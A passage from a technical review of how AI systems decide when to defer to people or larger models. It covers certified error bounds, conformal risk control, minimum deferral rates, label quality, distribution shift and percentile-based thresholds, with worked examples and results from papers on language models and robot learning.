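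Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on an image classifier that was right on 93.5% of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and set δ at 0.001. With a target error rate of 1%, the classifier answered 78.6% of a separate set of test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a 5% target, it answered 96.0% and got 4.9% wrong. They used the network's highest output as the score and didn't need to calibrate it, because the method uses the score only to rank images and estimates the error rate at each cutoff from labelled data.

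No threshold helps, however, if too many of the answers ranked as most reliable are wrong. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tuned thresholds on labelled data without adding a margin. Their scores included semantic entropy, which samples several answers to a question and measures how much their meanings differ. Some models gave the same wrong answer each time, so those mistakes got the same score as the most reliable answers. When Ministral 8B answered biomedical questions, the error rate stayed well above the strictest targets. A margin would have been safer because the procedure would have rejected those thresholds, but the system would then have deferred on nearly every question. The error rate followed the targets more closely when Phillips and colleagues combined entropy with a small classifier that predicts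 from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right.

### Which error rate the guarantee limits

The procedure above limits the error on answered cases with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the labelled sample. Several well-known methods have similar-sounding guarantees but limit different quantities.

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) covers any bounded loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. For deferral, the usual choice is a loss of 1 when the system answers and is wrong, and 0 when it is right or defers. The method then picks the loosest threshold for which

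(wrong answers + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is now the number of all labelled cases, including the deferred ones. The added 1 treats the next, unseen case as though it were a mistake. The proof needs only exchangeability, meaning that the labelled cases and the new case could have arrived in any order with equal probability. Each of the n + 1 cases is then equally likely to be the new one, so a threshold that meets the target on all of them together also meets it, on average, for the new one. The method doesn't know the new case's outcome, so it assumes the worst. This can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold never adds mistakes.

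Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied this to the language model Gemini Pro. Their score counts how many of the model's sampled answers to a question agree with each other, as judged by the model itself. The procedure kept the error within its limit on both short trivia answers and a dataset with longer responses.

In the running example with a 10% target, conformal risk control would let the system answer 900 cases, because (90 + 1)/1,001 is 9.1%. The Hoeffding procedure allowed only 600 with the same data and nominal target. Part of the difference is that the added 1 raises the estimated risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, while the Hoeffding margin adds 4 or 5 points.

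The rest of the difference comes from what the two methods count. Conformal abstention limits wrong answers as a share of all cases, and counts deferred cases as harmless. Dividing that share by the share of cases answered gives the error rate among answered cases. A system that answers one case in five can meet a 10% limit even if half its answers are wrong, because those wrong answers make up only 10% of all cases.

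The guarantee also holds only on average over possible labelled samples, and an operator has just one sample. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show that this average alone places only a weak limit on the error rate for a single sample. With a 5% target, it directly implies only that the true error rate is at least 50% in at most a tenth of samples. They therefore also give versions with larger margins that hold with high probability.

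Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that the chance of a right answer given that the model answered is the more useful quantity, since anyone can see whether it answered. Their method fixes the share of cases to answer and then bounds the accuracy of those answers with Bayes' rule:

accuracy among answers = (share of right answers kept × overall accuracy) / share of cases answered.

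In the example, keeping the top 600 cases keeps 570 of the 870 right answers, or 65.5%. Multiplying that share by the overall accuracy of 87% and dividing by 60% gives 95%. The published bound treats the accuracy observed on the labelled cases as the model's true accuracy, so it is less certain than it looks when the sample is small. Across six datasets, 75.0% of the answers were right on average.

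Conformal risk control can't simply switch to the answered-case error, because that error can rise as the threshold gets stricter. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, warns that the original method can then miss its target by any amount. The usual workaround replaces the error rate with a running total, in which each wrong answer adds 1 − α and each right answer subtracts α. The total is zero or less exactly when the answered-case error is at most α. With a 10% target, the top 600 cases in the example give 30 × 0.9 − 570 × 0.1 = −30, and the top 900 give 90 × 0.9 − 810 × 0.1 = 0. But the total can rise and fall as the threshold loosens, so the loosest threshold with a total of zero or less may meet that condition only by chance.

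Angelopoulos measures how exposed a procedure is to this kind of luck. Remove one case from the data, choose the threshold again, and count how many places it has moved in the ranking. If K is the largest such move, the answered-case error can exceed the target by at most

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × (average K) / (n + 1).

With 999 labelled cases, a 10% target and an average K of 5, the excess is at most 0.9 percentage points. K is small when the score ranks cases well, because the error rate then crosses the target at one clear point.

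Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, constructed an example in which taking the loosest threshold that passes gives an average error above the target, even though all the data come from one unchanging source. Their repair starts from a strict threshold that has passed on separate data and limits how far the operator may loosen it. The limit depends on a reserve, the share of cases answered times the gap between the target and the error rate. In the example, the reserve is 0.6 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.03. If the reserve were known exactly, 1,000 further labelled cases would allow the operator to loosen the threshold by about 33 cases.

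A system can answer more questions if its operator accepts a weaker guarantee. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) uses a method whose guarantee holds only as the labelled sample grows without limit. With a 15% target, the average error was 14.3% on one dataset and 13.8% on another, and the models answered 6 to 7 percentage points more of the questions than under a Hoeffding rule. However, the method does not guarantee similar results for an operator with a few hundred labelled cases.

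Conformal prediction sets, the older method behind these approaches, give a different kind of guarantee. The system returns a set of possible answers, and the set includes the right one in at least, say, 90% of cases. If the system acts only when the set contains a single answer, more than 10% of its actions may still be wrong, because the 90% is an average over sets of all sizes. For example, if 500 of 1,000 sets contain a single answer and all 100 failures fall among them, 20% of the system's actions are wrong. Saeed and colleagues tried this rule on tasks unlike the calibration data, with sets built for a 10% failure rate. The average error rate among answered cases was 24.5% with a small model and 12.1% with a larger one. On the same tasks, a threshold that had passed an exact test of answered-case error kept it to 6.4% and 4.8%, so the unfamiliar tasks explain only part of the failure.

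| Quantity limited | Method | How firmly it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of answers | Geifman and El-Yaniv; Kotte | With probability 1 − δ over labelled samples |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers | Wang and colleagues | On average over labelled samples, once the starting threshold has passed |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers | Lin and Dong | Only as the sample grows without limit |
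| Wrong answers as a share of all cases | *Conformal Risk Control*; Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues | On average over labelled samples |
| Sets that miss the right answer, as a share of all cases | Conformal prediction sets | On average over labelled samples |

### The least a system must defer

Before choosing among these methods, an operator can check whether the target is affordable. Let μ be the base error rate, α the highest acceptable answered-case error, and p the share of cases the system answers. Every mistake the model would make falls either among the answered cases or among the deferred ones. The answered cases contribute at most αp. The deferred cases contribute at most 1 − p, which happens if the model would have got every one of them wrong. So

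μ ≤ αp + (1 − p),

and rearranging gives

share deferred = 1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

This minimum holds for any score and any amount of labelled data. Kotte gives the example of finding names in news text with a 10% target. A model with 72 billion parameters has a base error rate of 0.24 and must defer at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6% of cases. A model with 3 billion parameters has a base error rate of 0.42 and must defer at least 35.6%. The averages over five models show how much the minimum varies with the task:

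| Task | Base error rate | Minimum deferral for a 10% target |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting fields into a fixed format | 3.3% | none |
| Humanities exam questions | 33.3% | 25.9% |
| Finding names in news text | 35.6% | 28.4% |
| Trivia questions | 44.1% | 37.9% |
| Questions people typed into a search engine | 80.4% | 78.2% |

An operator whose reviewers can take only 20% of cases has therefore already given up the 10% target on the last four tasks.

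If the target applies to all cases, as in conformal abstention, the minimum deferral rate is slightly lower. Each deferral removes at most one mistake, so the system must defer at least μ − α of the cases, or 14% for the larger model.

Real systems defer far more than the minimum because they can't reliably identify which answers are wrong. In the running example, the base error rate is 13%, and reaching a 5% target requires deferring at least 8.4%, or 85 of the 1,000 cases. The actual rule defers 400. Ranking the cases better can reduce that number to as few as 85, but lowering the minimum for the same target requires a more accurate model.

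The minimum also explains why certification so often fails. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with target error rates of 20% or lower. The Hoeffding bound certified 51 of them, and the most sensitive of three bounds certified 80, or 11%. Most of the successes were on the easy extraction task. When the target was relaxed to 40%, the best bound certified 28% of the combinations for finding names and 13% of those for answering questions. An error rate of 40% is too high for most unsupervised work, although Kotte suggests such targets can still help sort cases when the alternative is no guarantee.

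### What counts as a mistake

All these calculations rely on labels that reflect someone's decision about what counts as a mistake, and one threshold may not cover every kind of mistake. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) separates wrong answers from attempts to answer questions that have no answer. A score for whether a question is answerable was a poor guide to whether the model's answer was right. With that score alone, no tested model could be certified to have a wrong-answer rate below 31%. The proposed system answers only if each of two scores passes its own threshold. It chooses the thresholds on one set of labelled cases and tests them on another. Each test has a 5% chance of a false pass, so the limits on both error rates hold together with at least 90% probability.

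It also matters whether the threshold applies to a whole answer or to each claim in it. A biography may contain dozens of claims, and deferring on the whole text because one date is doubtful discards the other claims. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) applies the threshold to single claims. When the model's confidence in a claim is too low, it writes a vaguer version, such as a birth year instead of a birth date. The error rate is then the share of claims that are wrong, and the operator can choose the threshold to meet a target for that rate.

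If the labels are wrong, the certified error rate is wrong too. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied models that translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Each model wrote 50 queries per question, and the confidence score was the share of queries that returned the most common result. Conformal risk control then set a threshold so that at most 10% of all questions would get a wrong answer. The labels came from a common automatic check, which runs the model's query and a reference query on one database and compares the results. Two queries with different meanings can easily return the same result, so the check accepts some wrong answers.

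When two SQL experts judged the answers without seeing the automatic verdicts, the error was 20.0% of all questions for one model and 17.2% for another. The experts also disagreed with a stricter check that runs each pair of queries on several databases. They judged only 36–37% of the answers it rejected to be wrong, along with 15–18% of those it accepted. Liu and colleagues traced many of the false rejections to vague questions and faulty reference queries in the benchmark. The 10% limit was calculated correctly, but from labels based on a definition of "wrong" that the experts did not share. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not have revealed this.

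### When new cases differ from the test data

The guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. The methods are reliable when this assumption holds. Over five random splits of each dataset, Kotte found that one of the 409 thresholds certified with the most sensitive bound violated its guarantee.

The error rate at a fixed threshold can change when the mix of cases changes, even if the model performs exactly as before on each type. Suppose a threshold leaves 2% errors on easy questions and 18% on hard ones. If the answered test questions are half easy and half hard, the average error rate is 10%. If hard questions later make up three-quarters of those answered, the average rises to 14%. In both cases, 18% of the answers to hard questions are wrong, which the average alone doesn't show.

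Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested three small language models on multiple-choice questions. When the mix of groups changed moderately, a single certified threshold violated the per-group error budget in up to 47% of trials. They also certified a separate threshold for each group, with groups defined by features such as difficulty. On a set of school science questions, two of the three models then had no violations in 500 trials, but the share of questions these two answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

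Separate thresholds require more labelled data, partly because the groups must share both the test set and δ, the allowed probability of certifying a threshold that misses its target. With five groups, δ falls from 0.1 to 0.02 for each, and the number of correct answers, with no errors, needed to certify a 10% target rises from 22 to 38 per group. A group of rare cases may never supply that many. Separate thresholds also protect only the groups the operator thought to define.

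Failures are worse when the new cases differ in kind from the labelled ones. Saeed and colleagues certified thresholds for a 10% target on familiar tasks plus two extra ones, then ran 27 tests on data that differed in subject, in the frequency of each right answer or in the list of options. A threshold on the model's highest probability exceeded the target in 15 tests with the small model and 5 with the larger one. A threshold on a learned score, which also used the number of options and the gap between the top two probabilities, exceeded it in 5 and 3. A highest probability of 0.6 is weaker evidence among 4 options than among 77, which may explain why the learned score carried over better. Even a valid guarantee with δ = 0.1 would permit nearly 3 failures in 27 tests on average, although these tests are not independent because they share many items.

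On two of the new tasks, no threshold could have done well. In one, the small model had to sort banking messages into 77 categories, and its accuracy fell to 19.2%, from 78.5% on familiar tasks. On both tasks, 30–60% of even the model's most confident 5% of answers were wrong. Elsewhere, Saeed and colleagues reduced the violations by certifying one threshold on the familiar tasks and another on the two extra tasks, then applying the stricter one to every case. With their full score, this rule exceeded the target in 3 and 2 tests, while the larger model answered 7.4 percentage points fewer of the shifted cases than under the main version of their system. They noticed the rule only while analysing the results, so it still needs a separate test.

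Kotte found similar failures with thresholds that stayed fixed after certification. Splitting two datasets by their original order, to imitate the passage of time, led to violations in 15 of 25 configurations. In another test, making the riskiest cases up to three times as common raised the violation rate from 8% to 56%. When the threshold came from one dataset and the cases from another, the error exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers. Base error rates on the new datasets ranged from 40% to 84%, so any rule that met the target had to defer at least 33% to 82% of cases, depending on the dataset. The few runs that met the target deferred almost every case.

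Rules that keep adjusting to observed mistakes can correct some of these failures. A static threshold leads to more deferrals on harder cases only if those cases lower the model's scores. Saeed and colleagues tested an extreme case by deleting the right option from the list, so that every answer was wrong. With a certified threshold on the learned score, the larger model still answered about 83% of the questions.

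## Thresholds set from the system's own recent scores

Certifying a threshold requires labelled cases, and new ones whenever the model or its work changes. Confidence scores are easier to get because the system already computes one for every case. With a self-relative threshold, which uses only these scores, the system defers when a new score is unusually low compared with its recent ones.

### Three definitions of "unusually low"

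Let s be the score of a new case. The operator chooses a reference period, such as the last W cases, and the simplest rule is a percentile of the scores in it:

defer if s < Q(p),

where Q(p) is the score that a share p of the reference scores fall below. With p = 0.1 and W = 1,000, the system defers cases that would rank among the lowest 100 of its last 1,000 scores.

Another rule subtracts a margin d from a running average m:

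defer if s < m − d.

The average can be the plain mean of the last W scores, or it can give recent scores more weight. In the weighted version, after each case the system replaces m with λm + (1 − λ)s, where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.99, a score from 100 cases ago still counts about 37% as much as the latest one. *Believe Your Model* (2026) uses this kind of weighted average as a confidence threshold for successive steps in a model's reasoning. A larger λ made the threshold smoother but hardly changed the method's accuracy.

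The last common form is the standardised drop, or z-score, which divides the distance from the average by the standard deviation σ of the reference scores:

z = (s − m)/σ, and defer if z < −k.

In the running example's first week, the average score is 0.87 and the standard deviation is about 0.11. "Defer the lowest 40%", a margin of 0.05 and k = 0.5 all send the same 400 cases to review, as does the fixed cutoff of 0.9. The rules diverge if an update changes the scores but leaves their order and the model's accuracy as they were. The table shows how many of the 1,000 cases each rule defers once the reference period contains only scores from the updated model:

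| Change to the scores | New scores | Below 0.9 | Lowest 40% | Average minus 0.05 | z below −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| All fall by 0.10 | 0.85, 0.70, 0.50 | 1,000 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Gaps shrink to a tenth | 0.995, 0.98, 0.96 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Uneven, same order | 0.95, 0.94, 0.10 | 100 | 400 | 100 | 100 |

### Why the order of the scores is enough

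The percentile rule defers the same cases in every row because it depends only on the order of the scores. This holds only if the change applies to both the new case's score and the reference scores. The z-score rule is guaranteed to defer the same cases only when all the scores shift by the same amount or stretch by the same factor, and the rule that uses the average with a fixed margin is guaranteed to do so only when they all shift by the same amount.

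A percentile rule therefore keeps its deferral rate steady without labels. In the second row, the fixed cutoff sends all 1,000 cases to review, at a cost of 1,000 units. The rule "defer the lowest 40%" still picks the right 400 cases and costs 700, as before. An operator could get the same result by lowering the fixed cutoff to 0.8, but would need labelled cases to learn that a score of 0.85 now means 95% accuracy. The percentile rule adjusts automatically, but it would adjust in the same way if the scores had fallen because the model had got worse.

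Replacing a model risks changing the scale of the scores. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that implicit escalation thresholds varied within every model family they tested. Some models mostly overestimated their own accuracy, while others mostly underestimated it. A cutoff tuned for one model could therefore send reviewers far too many cases after a switch to its successor, or almost none.

When scores are badly scaled, a fixed threshold can defer far more cases than necessary. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a factory-inspection classifier for surface defects that sent every image scored below 0.90 to a person. On 270 test images, the person would have received 237, or 88%. The classifier was right on all 223 images scored between 0.60 and 0.90, though its average confidence on them was only 80%. Its only two errors were among the 14 images scored below 0.60. Deferring the lowest-scoring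 10% would have caught both errors with 27 reviews. Two errors are too few to recommend 10% as a setting, but the test shows that the scores could rank cases well even though their values were far too low.

The benefit depends on how well the scores rank the system's decisions. In the Doom experiments described earlier, Bailo compared the small models at the same 30% deferral rate. Models with higher AUROCs gained more over random deferral, and the rank correlation between AUROC and gain was 0.87. One model given extra training for the task was no more accurate on the test than the version without it. But its AUROC was 0.87, and deferring half of its decisions raised the combined accuracy to 82%, close to the 86% of a pairing that used a specialised model.

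Confidence estimates can also rank longer tasks well. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) ranked whole episodes of work by estimated confidence and dropped the lowest 10%. Accuracy on the remaining episodes rose in all 36 combinations tested, by an average of 4.8 percentage points. The lowest fifth of episodes contained half of all the errors, so reviewing only those would have missed the other half.

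Ranking cases determines which go to the helper first, but not how many should go. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025) describes a system in which a language model reads medical reports and gives the probability p that a patient has a disorder. The system converts p to 2|p − 0.5|, so a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.2 and one of 0.05 becomes 0.9. It defers the cases with the lowest values first, and the number it defers depends on "operational constraints and/or risk appetite".

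### Which past scores to use

A rolling reference period contains the most recent scores and drops the oldest as new ones arrive. A frozen one keeps the same scores after a chosen date, which makes the percentile a fixed threshold. A cumulative one keeps every score since launch.

The choice of reference period determines how fast the rule adapts. Suppose an update lowers every score in the running example by 0.20, again without affecting accuracy. The best cases now score 0.75, which is below the old cutoff, so "defer the lowest 40%" defers everything until the new scores make up a third of the reference period. A rolling period of 1,000 cases reaches that point after 333 cases and returns to the correct 400 deferrals per 1,000 cases within about a week. A cumulative record that already holds 50 weeks of old scores takes another 25 weeks, during which all 1,000 cases a week go to review.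 With a frozen period, every case goes to review until someone replaces the reference scores.

An operator can avoid the delay by saving past cases and rescoring them with the updated model. The reference scores and the new ones are then on the same scale from the first day.

A threshold set from a short reference period adapts quickly but is noisy. With 100 reference scores and a target deferral rate of 10%, the true rate will typically be off by about 3 percentage points in either direction. With 1,000 scores, the error is about 1 point.

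The record must also include the scores of deferred cases. If the system in the example recorded only the cases it kept, the reference period would soon contain only scores of 0.95. The bottom 40% of that record would then be scores of 0.95, so the rule would defer a random 240 of the 600 cases with that score, along with every case that scored lower. Deferrals would rise from 400 to 640 even though the work hadn't changed.

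### What stays steady for the helper

A percentile threshold fixes the share of cases that go to review, so the number of reviews rises and falls with the number of cases. If weekly volume rises from 1,000 to 2,500 cases, deferring the lowest-scoring 40% produces 1,000 reviews instead of 400. The operator would have to cut the share to 16% to keep the number at 400.

Unlike a team of human reviewers, a model that handles deferred cases can expand its capacity with demand. *How Often Should a Recommender Call an LLM?* (2026) describes a shopping-recommendation router that may pass a request to a language model. The router caps spending on the language model at a fraction of its own running estimate of the value at stake, so the budget grows when that estimate rises. In tests, this method handled a 2.5-fold surge in demand better than a router that had the seasonal calendar.

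Routers that pass a set share of requests to a larger model can use the same percentile rule. *Signed Rescue Routing* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring each request by the chance that the larger model will correct a wrong answer from the small model, minus the chance that it will replace a right answer with a wrong one. Two small classifiers, trained on labelled examples of both models' answers, estimate these chances. For a live stream of requests, the paper proposes continually updating the cutoff from the percentile of the scores. The threshold is therefore relative to the system's own scores, although each score also depends on how the larger model is expected to perform.

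Wang and colleagues tested two Qwen models on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 61.8% with the small model alone, 67.6% when a quarter of the questions went to the larger one, and 69.4% when half did, but it fell to 68.9% when all of them did. A quota can require deferrals even after they start to lower accuracy, whereas a fixed cutoff at zero expected gain would stop at that point if the estimates were accurate. The exact figures deserve some caution, because the paper also reports that 69% of the calls at the one-quarter setting corrected a mistake. That would be 17% of all questions, but the larger model could correct mistakes on only 12.4% of them.

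### A robot with a budget for questions

The rule can also decide when a machine should hand control to a person. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) used it to train robots that ask for help while they learn. Earlier methods of this kind needed carefully tuned thresholds, but here the person sets only a desired intervention rate, α_h, the share of time steps at which the robot should request help.

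The robot computes two uncertainty scores for its current situation, or state. Novelty measures how much several versions of its control policy, each trained on a different sample of a person's demonstrations, disagree about what to do next. Risk is 1 minus an estimate of the robot's chance of finishing the task from that state, with later success counting for less. The threshold for each score is its (1 − α_h) quantile over all the states the robot has visited. With α_h at 0.01, the robot asks for help when either score is higher than in 99% of those states. The formula measures the risk of old states under the current policy, so it avoids comparing risk scores from different stages of training.

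The person keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to theirs and its risk is below the median for the states it has visited. This stricter condition prevents control from switching back and forth.

In a simulated task, a robot using *ThriftyDAgger* had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. It asked for help because of novelty on 1.15% of steps and because of risk on 0.79%. Each rate was near the 1% target, but either score could trigger a request, so the total was nearly twice the target. After training, the robot completed the task alone in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for a method in which a person watched throughout and chose when to step in, and 48 for the better of two earlier methods in which the robot asked for help. With help available, the *ThriftyDAgger* robot succeeded in all 20 trials.

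Ten volunteers then supervised three simulated robots at once while playing a memory game. The robots completed 9.2 tasks per session on average, compared with 5.1 for the next best methods, and asked for help 7.9 times instead of 10. The volunteers also found more matching pairs in the game. On a physical surgical robot that had to route a cable around pegs, the trained system succeeded alone in 12 of 15 trials, compared with 10 of 15 when a person had chosen the interventions.

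These comparisons test the whole method, and none of them replaced the percentiles with fixed cutoffs. The quality of the scores mattered, since removing either novelty or risk cut the robot's solo success rate on the ring task to 49%.

The budget also limited how often the robot asked for help but not how much the person did after each request. In successful training episodes on the ring task, the person performed 43.6 actions on average and the robot 60, so the person was in control 42% of the time even though the request rate was about 2%. Under the best earlier method that let the robot ask, the person was in control about 11% of the time. An operator who wants to limit staff hours has to count the length of each intervention as well as the number of requests.

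Hoque and colleagues suggest lowering α_h at night, when fewer people are available. This fits the rule's purpose, which is to ration attention.

### Filtering a model's own attempts

Language models can apply a percentile threshold to their attempts at a single question. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed DeepConf, which has a model try a problem many times, drops the attempts whose confidence falls below a chosen percentile, and takes a vote among the rest. DeepConf filters the model's own attempts and does not defer to people, but its threshold has the same form as the deference rules above.

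DeepConf sets a new threshold for each question, using the scores of 16 warm-up attempts. Its confidence measure is high when the model concentrates its probability on a few possible next words. DeepConf averages this measure over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) and scores each attempt by its least confident window. To keep the top 10% of attempts, it sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of the warm-up scores. Later attempts stop as soon as a window falls below the threshold, because no later window can raise an attempt's score. The remaining attempts vote, weighted by confidence, until one answer has 95% of the weight or the model has made 512 attempts.

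Because each question gets its own reference period, a hard problem still gets an answer even though every attempt at it has lower confidence. A fixed cutoff might discard them all. However, 16 scores give only a rough estimate of a percentile. The top 10% of 16 is one or two attempts, so a threshold meant to keep 10% of later attempts could easily keep 5% or 20%.

The main accuracy tests computed the percentile from all 512 completed attempts at each question. The examples below score each attempt by its last 2,048 tokens and compare the filtered votes with a plain majority vote. All four tests are mathematics competitions.

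| Model and test | Majority vote | Keep top 90% | Keep top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 91.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Across 14 combinations of model and test, and two ways of scoring attempts, keeping the top-scoring 10% of attempts raised accuracy in 18 of 28 comparisons and lowered it in 8. Sometimes accuracy rose with one score and fell with the other. For GPT-OSS-120B on BRUMO 2025, it rose from 86.7% to 89.4% when the score came from the end of each attempt, but fell to 82.9% when the score came from the least confident tenth of the windows.

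Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to problems on which the model is confident and wrong. On such a problem, a strict percentile cutoff removes the low-confidence attempts that had the right answer. Keeping the most confident 90% of attempts was safer but gained much less.

When the live version, with its 16 warm-up attempts, kept the top 10%, it used 44–85% fewer tokens on the mathematics tests than 512 full attempts did, partly because voting could stop early. Accuracy fell in 3 of the 12 comparisons, each time by less than one percentage point.

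*A Single Revision Step Improves Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up that tried to correct the confident mistakes that pass the filter. For each remaining attempt, the model was given a summary of the leading answers, with a sample of the reasoning for each, and could revise the attempt's answer once. GPT-OSS-120B then solved 28 of 30 problems on HMMT 2025, compared with 25 under the paper's version of DeepConf. The difference is small, but it is consistent with the view that filtering by confidence alone had let wrong attempts through.

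### Thresholds that last one session

An agent can also build its reference period during a single job. *Learning to Choose* (Loachamin-Suntaxi, Lazar and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of language-model agents that choose a statistical method, write the code and evaluate the result. Between steps, the system measures how similar one agent's output is to what the previous agent specified. If the similarity is too low, the system sends the work back for another try or passes a warning to the next agent, without involving a person in either case.

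Each threshold starts at a value set by hand, such as 0.30 for the check that a proposed method suits the problem. It then adjusts to the similarity scores from the session, rising when the agents' outputs match well and falling, down to a fixed floor, when the problem is harder to match. Some of the test sessions had only five rounds, so their running estimates were based on few scores.

Loachamin-Suntaxi and colleagues treat a threshold that falls throughout a session as a warning sign. It means the checks are becoming more permissive, usually because the system's library of example code has gaps or the prompts are poor. Logging the threshold is useful because an operator who saw only the share of failed checks could miss the change.

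### When the system gets better

A constant deferral rate wastes effort if the system improves. Suppose that training raises the model in the running example to 99% accuracy on the 600 easiest cases, 98% on the next 300 and 95% on the last 100, and that its scores rise to match. The fixed cutoff of 0.9 now correctly defers nothing, which results in 17 mistakes and costs 170 units. The rule "defer the lowest 40%" still sends 400 cases to review, however high their scores are, and costs 460 units.

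Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, criticise methods with a preset intervention rate, including *ThriftyDAgger*, for this reason. In a simple driving simulation, *ThriftyDAgger* still triggered requests for help on straight, open road after 2,000 training steps. Their alternative, AIM, triggered requests only near traffic cones and a roadblock.

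AIM replaces uncertainty with a learned estimate of whether an expert would step in. Training pushes the estimate towards +1 where the agent's action differs from the expert's, and towards −1 for the expert's own actions. With the same 2,000 steps of expert help, agents trained with AIM completed 82% of driving routes, compared with 58% for *ThriftyDAgger*. In a task that involved navigating a grid of rooms, the figures were 63% and 42%. The experts in both tasks were trained neural networks, so the results don't show how well the method works with people.

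AIM's threshold is also a percentile. The agent asks for help when its score is in the top 5% of scores for the states it has visited, and the method keeps recomputing that cutoff with the current agent. Cai and colleagues argue that an improving agent asks for less help under AIM because its scores fall. But if all the scores fall and keep their order, the cutoff falls with them and the same states trigger requests. Help can still become rarer if the improved agent meets fewer of the situations that fill the top 5%, or if each intervention ends sooner.

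In the grid task, the expert supplied 9% of the training data under AIM and 27% under *ThriftyDAgger*. In the driving task, the shares were 24% and 21%, so AIM's advantage there probably came from asking at better moments. The operator has to lower the percentage to make requests fall reliably as a system improves, and needs evidence about accuracy beyond the scores to decide when to do so.

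## How a self-relative threshold absorbs a decline

Because a percentile threshold depends only on the order of the scores, it hardly reacts when they fall because the model has got worse.

Suppose the work in the running example becomes harder. The 600 cases that used to score 0.95 now score 0.80, the 300 that scored 0.80 now score 0.65, and the 100 that scored 0.60 now score 0.45. The scores are still calibrated, so the model is right on 480, 195 and 45 of these cases. If it answered everything, its base error rate would be 28%, or 280 mistakes a week instead of 130.

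The fixed rule "defer below 0.9" now sends all 1,000 cases to review. This raises the weekly cost from 700 units to 1,000 and leaves the model doing no useful work, but it also prevents the model from making mistakes.

A rolling percentile rule might defer any case scoring at or below the 400th-lowest of the last 1,000 scores. Before the decline, that cutoff is 0.80. Afterwards even the model's best cases score 0.80, so this rule also defers everything at first. As new scores replace old ones, the number below 0.80 rises from 100 to 400. It reaches 400 when all 1,000 scores are new. The cutoff is then 0.65, and the rule goes back to deferring 400 cases a week.

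| | Fixed: reviews | Fixed: cost | Percentile: reviews | Percentile: answered-case error | Percentile: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decline | 400 | 700 | 400 | 5% | 700 |
| First week after it | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | none answered | 1,000 |
| Every later week | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 20% | 1,600 |

From the second week on, the reviewers receive their usual number of cases, but the model makes 120 mistakes instead of 30 on the 600 cases it keeps. The operator would save 600 units a week by switching the model off.

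Other self-relative rules adapt even sooner. A rule that defers cases scoring more than 0.05 below the plain average of the last 1,000 scores returns to its usual deferral rate after about 133 cases, when that average has fallen from 0.87 to 0.85. A percentile rule that keeps ties instead of deferring them barely reacts, because the new top score of 0.80 equals the old middle score.

### When lower confidence means lower accuracy

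The example assumes that confidence falls along with accuracy. That isn't always true, and neither a fixed nor a relative threshold can detect a decline that leaves the confidence scores unchanged. But there is some evidence that language models become less confident on questions they start getting wrong. *Caliper* (2026) compared models' answers to causal-reasoning questions with their answers to altered versions. On questions about the effects of interventions, every model's confidence fell two to five times as much when the alteration turned a right answer into a wrong one as when the answer stayed right. For Qwen2.5-14B, the average drops were 0.135 and 0.025.

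*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studies pretrained models that make predictions from tables of data. It gives conditions under which the average drop in confidence tracks the drop in accuracy, including that confidence roughly matches accuracy on familiar cases. The paper measures the drop against a fixed set of familiar cases. If that set changed along with the new data, the measured drop would shrink back to zero.

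With a fixed threshold, a system can respond to falling confidence by deferring more often. *PAC Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that escalates uncertain problems to reasoning that uses more compute. The researchers set its threshold on MATH-500, a set of math problems, to keep an error measure below 3%, and then mixed in harder problems from the AIME competition. The harder problems exceeded the threshold more often, so the escalation rate rose with their share, and the error stayed below 3% in every mix. A threshold set at a fixed percentile of each mix's own uncertainty scores would have escalated the same share of problems every time.

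### How long an abrupt fall stays visible

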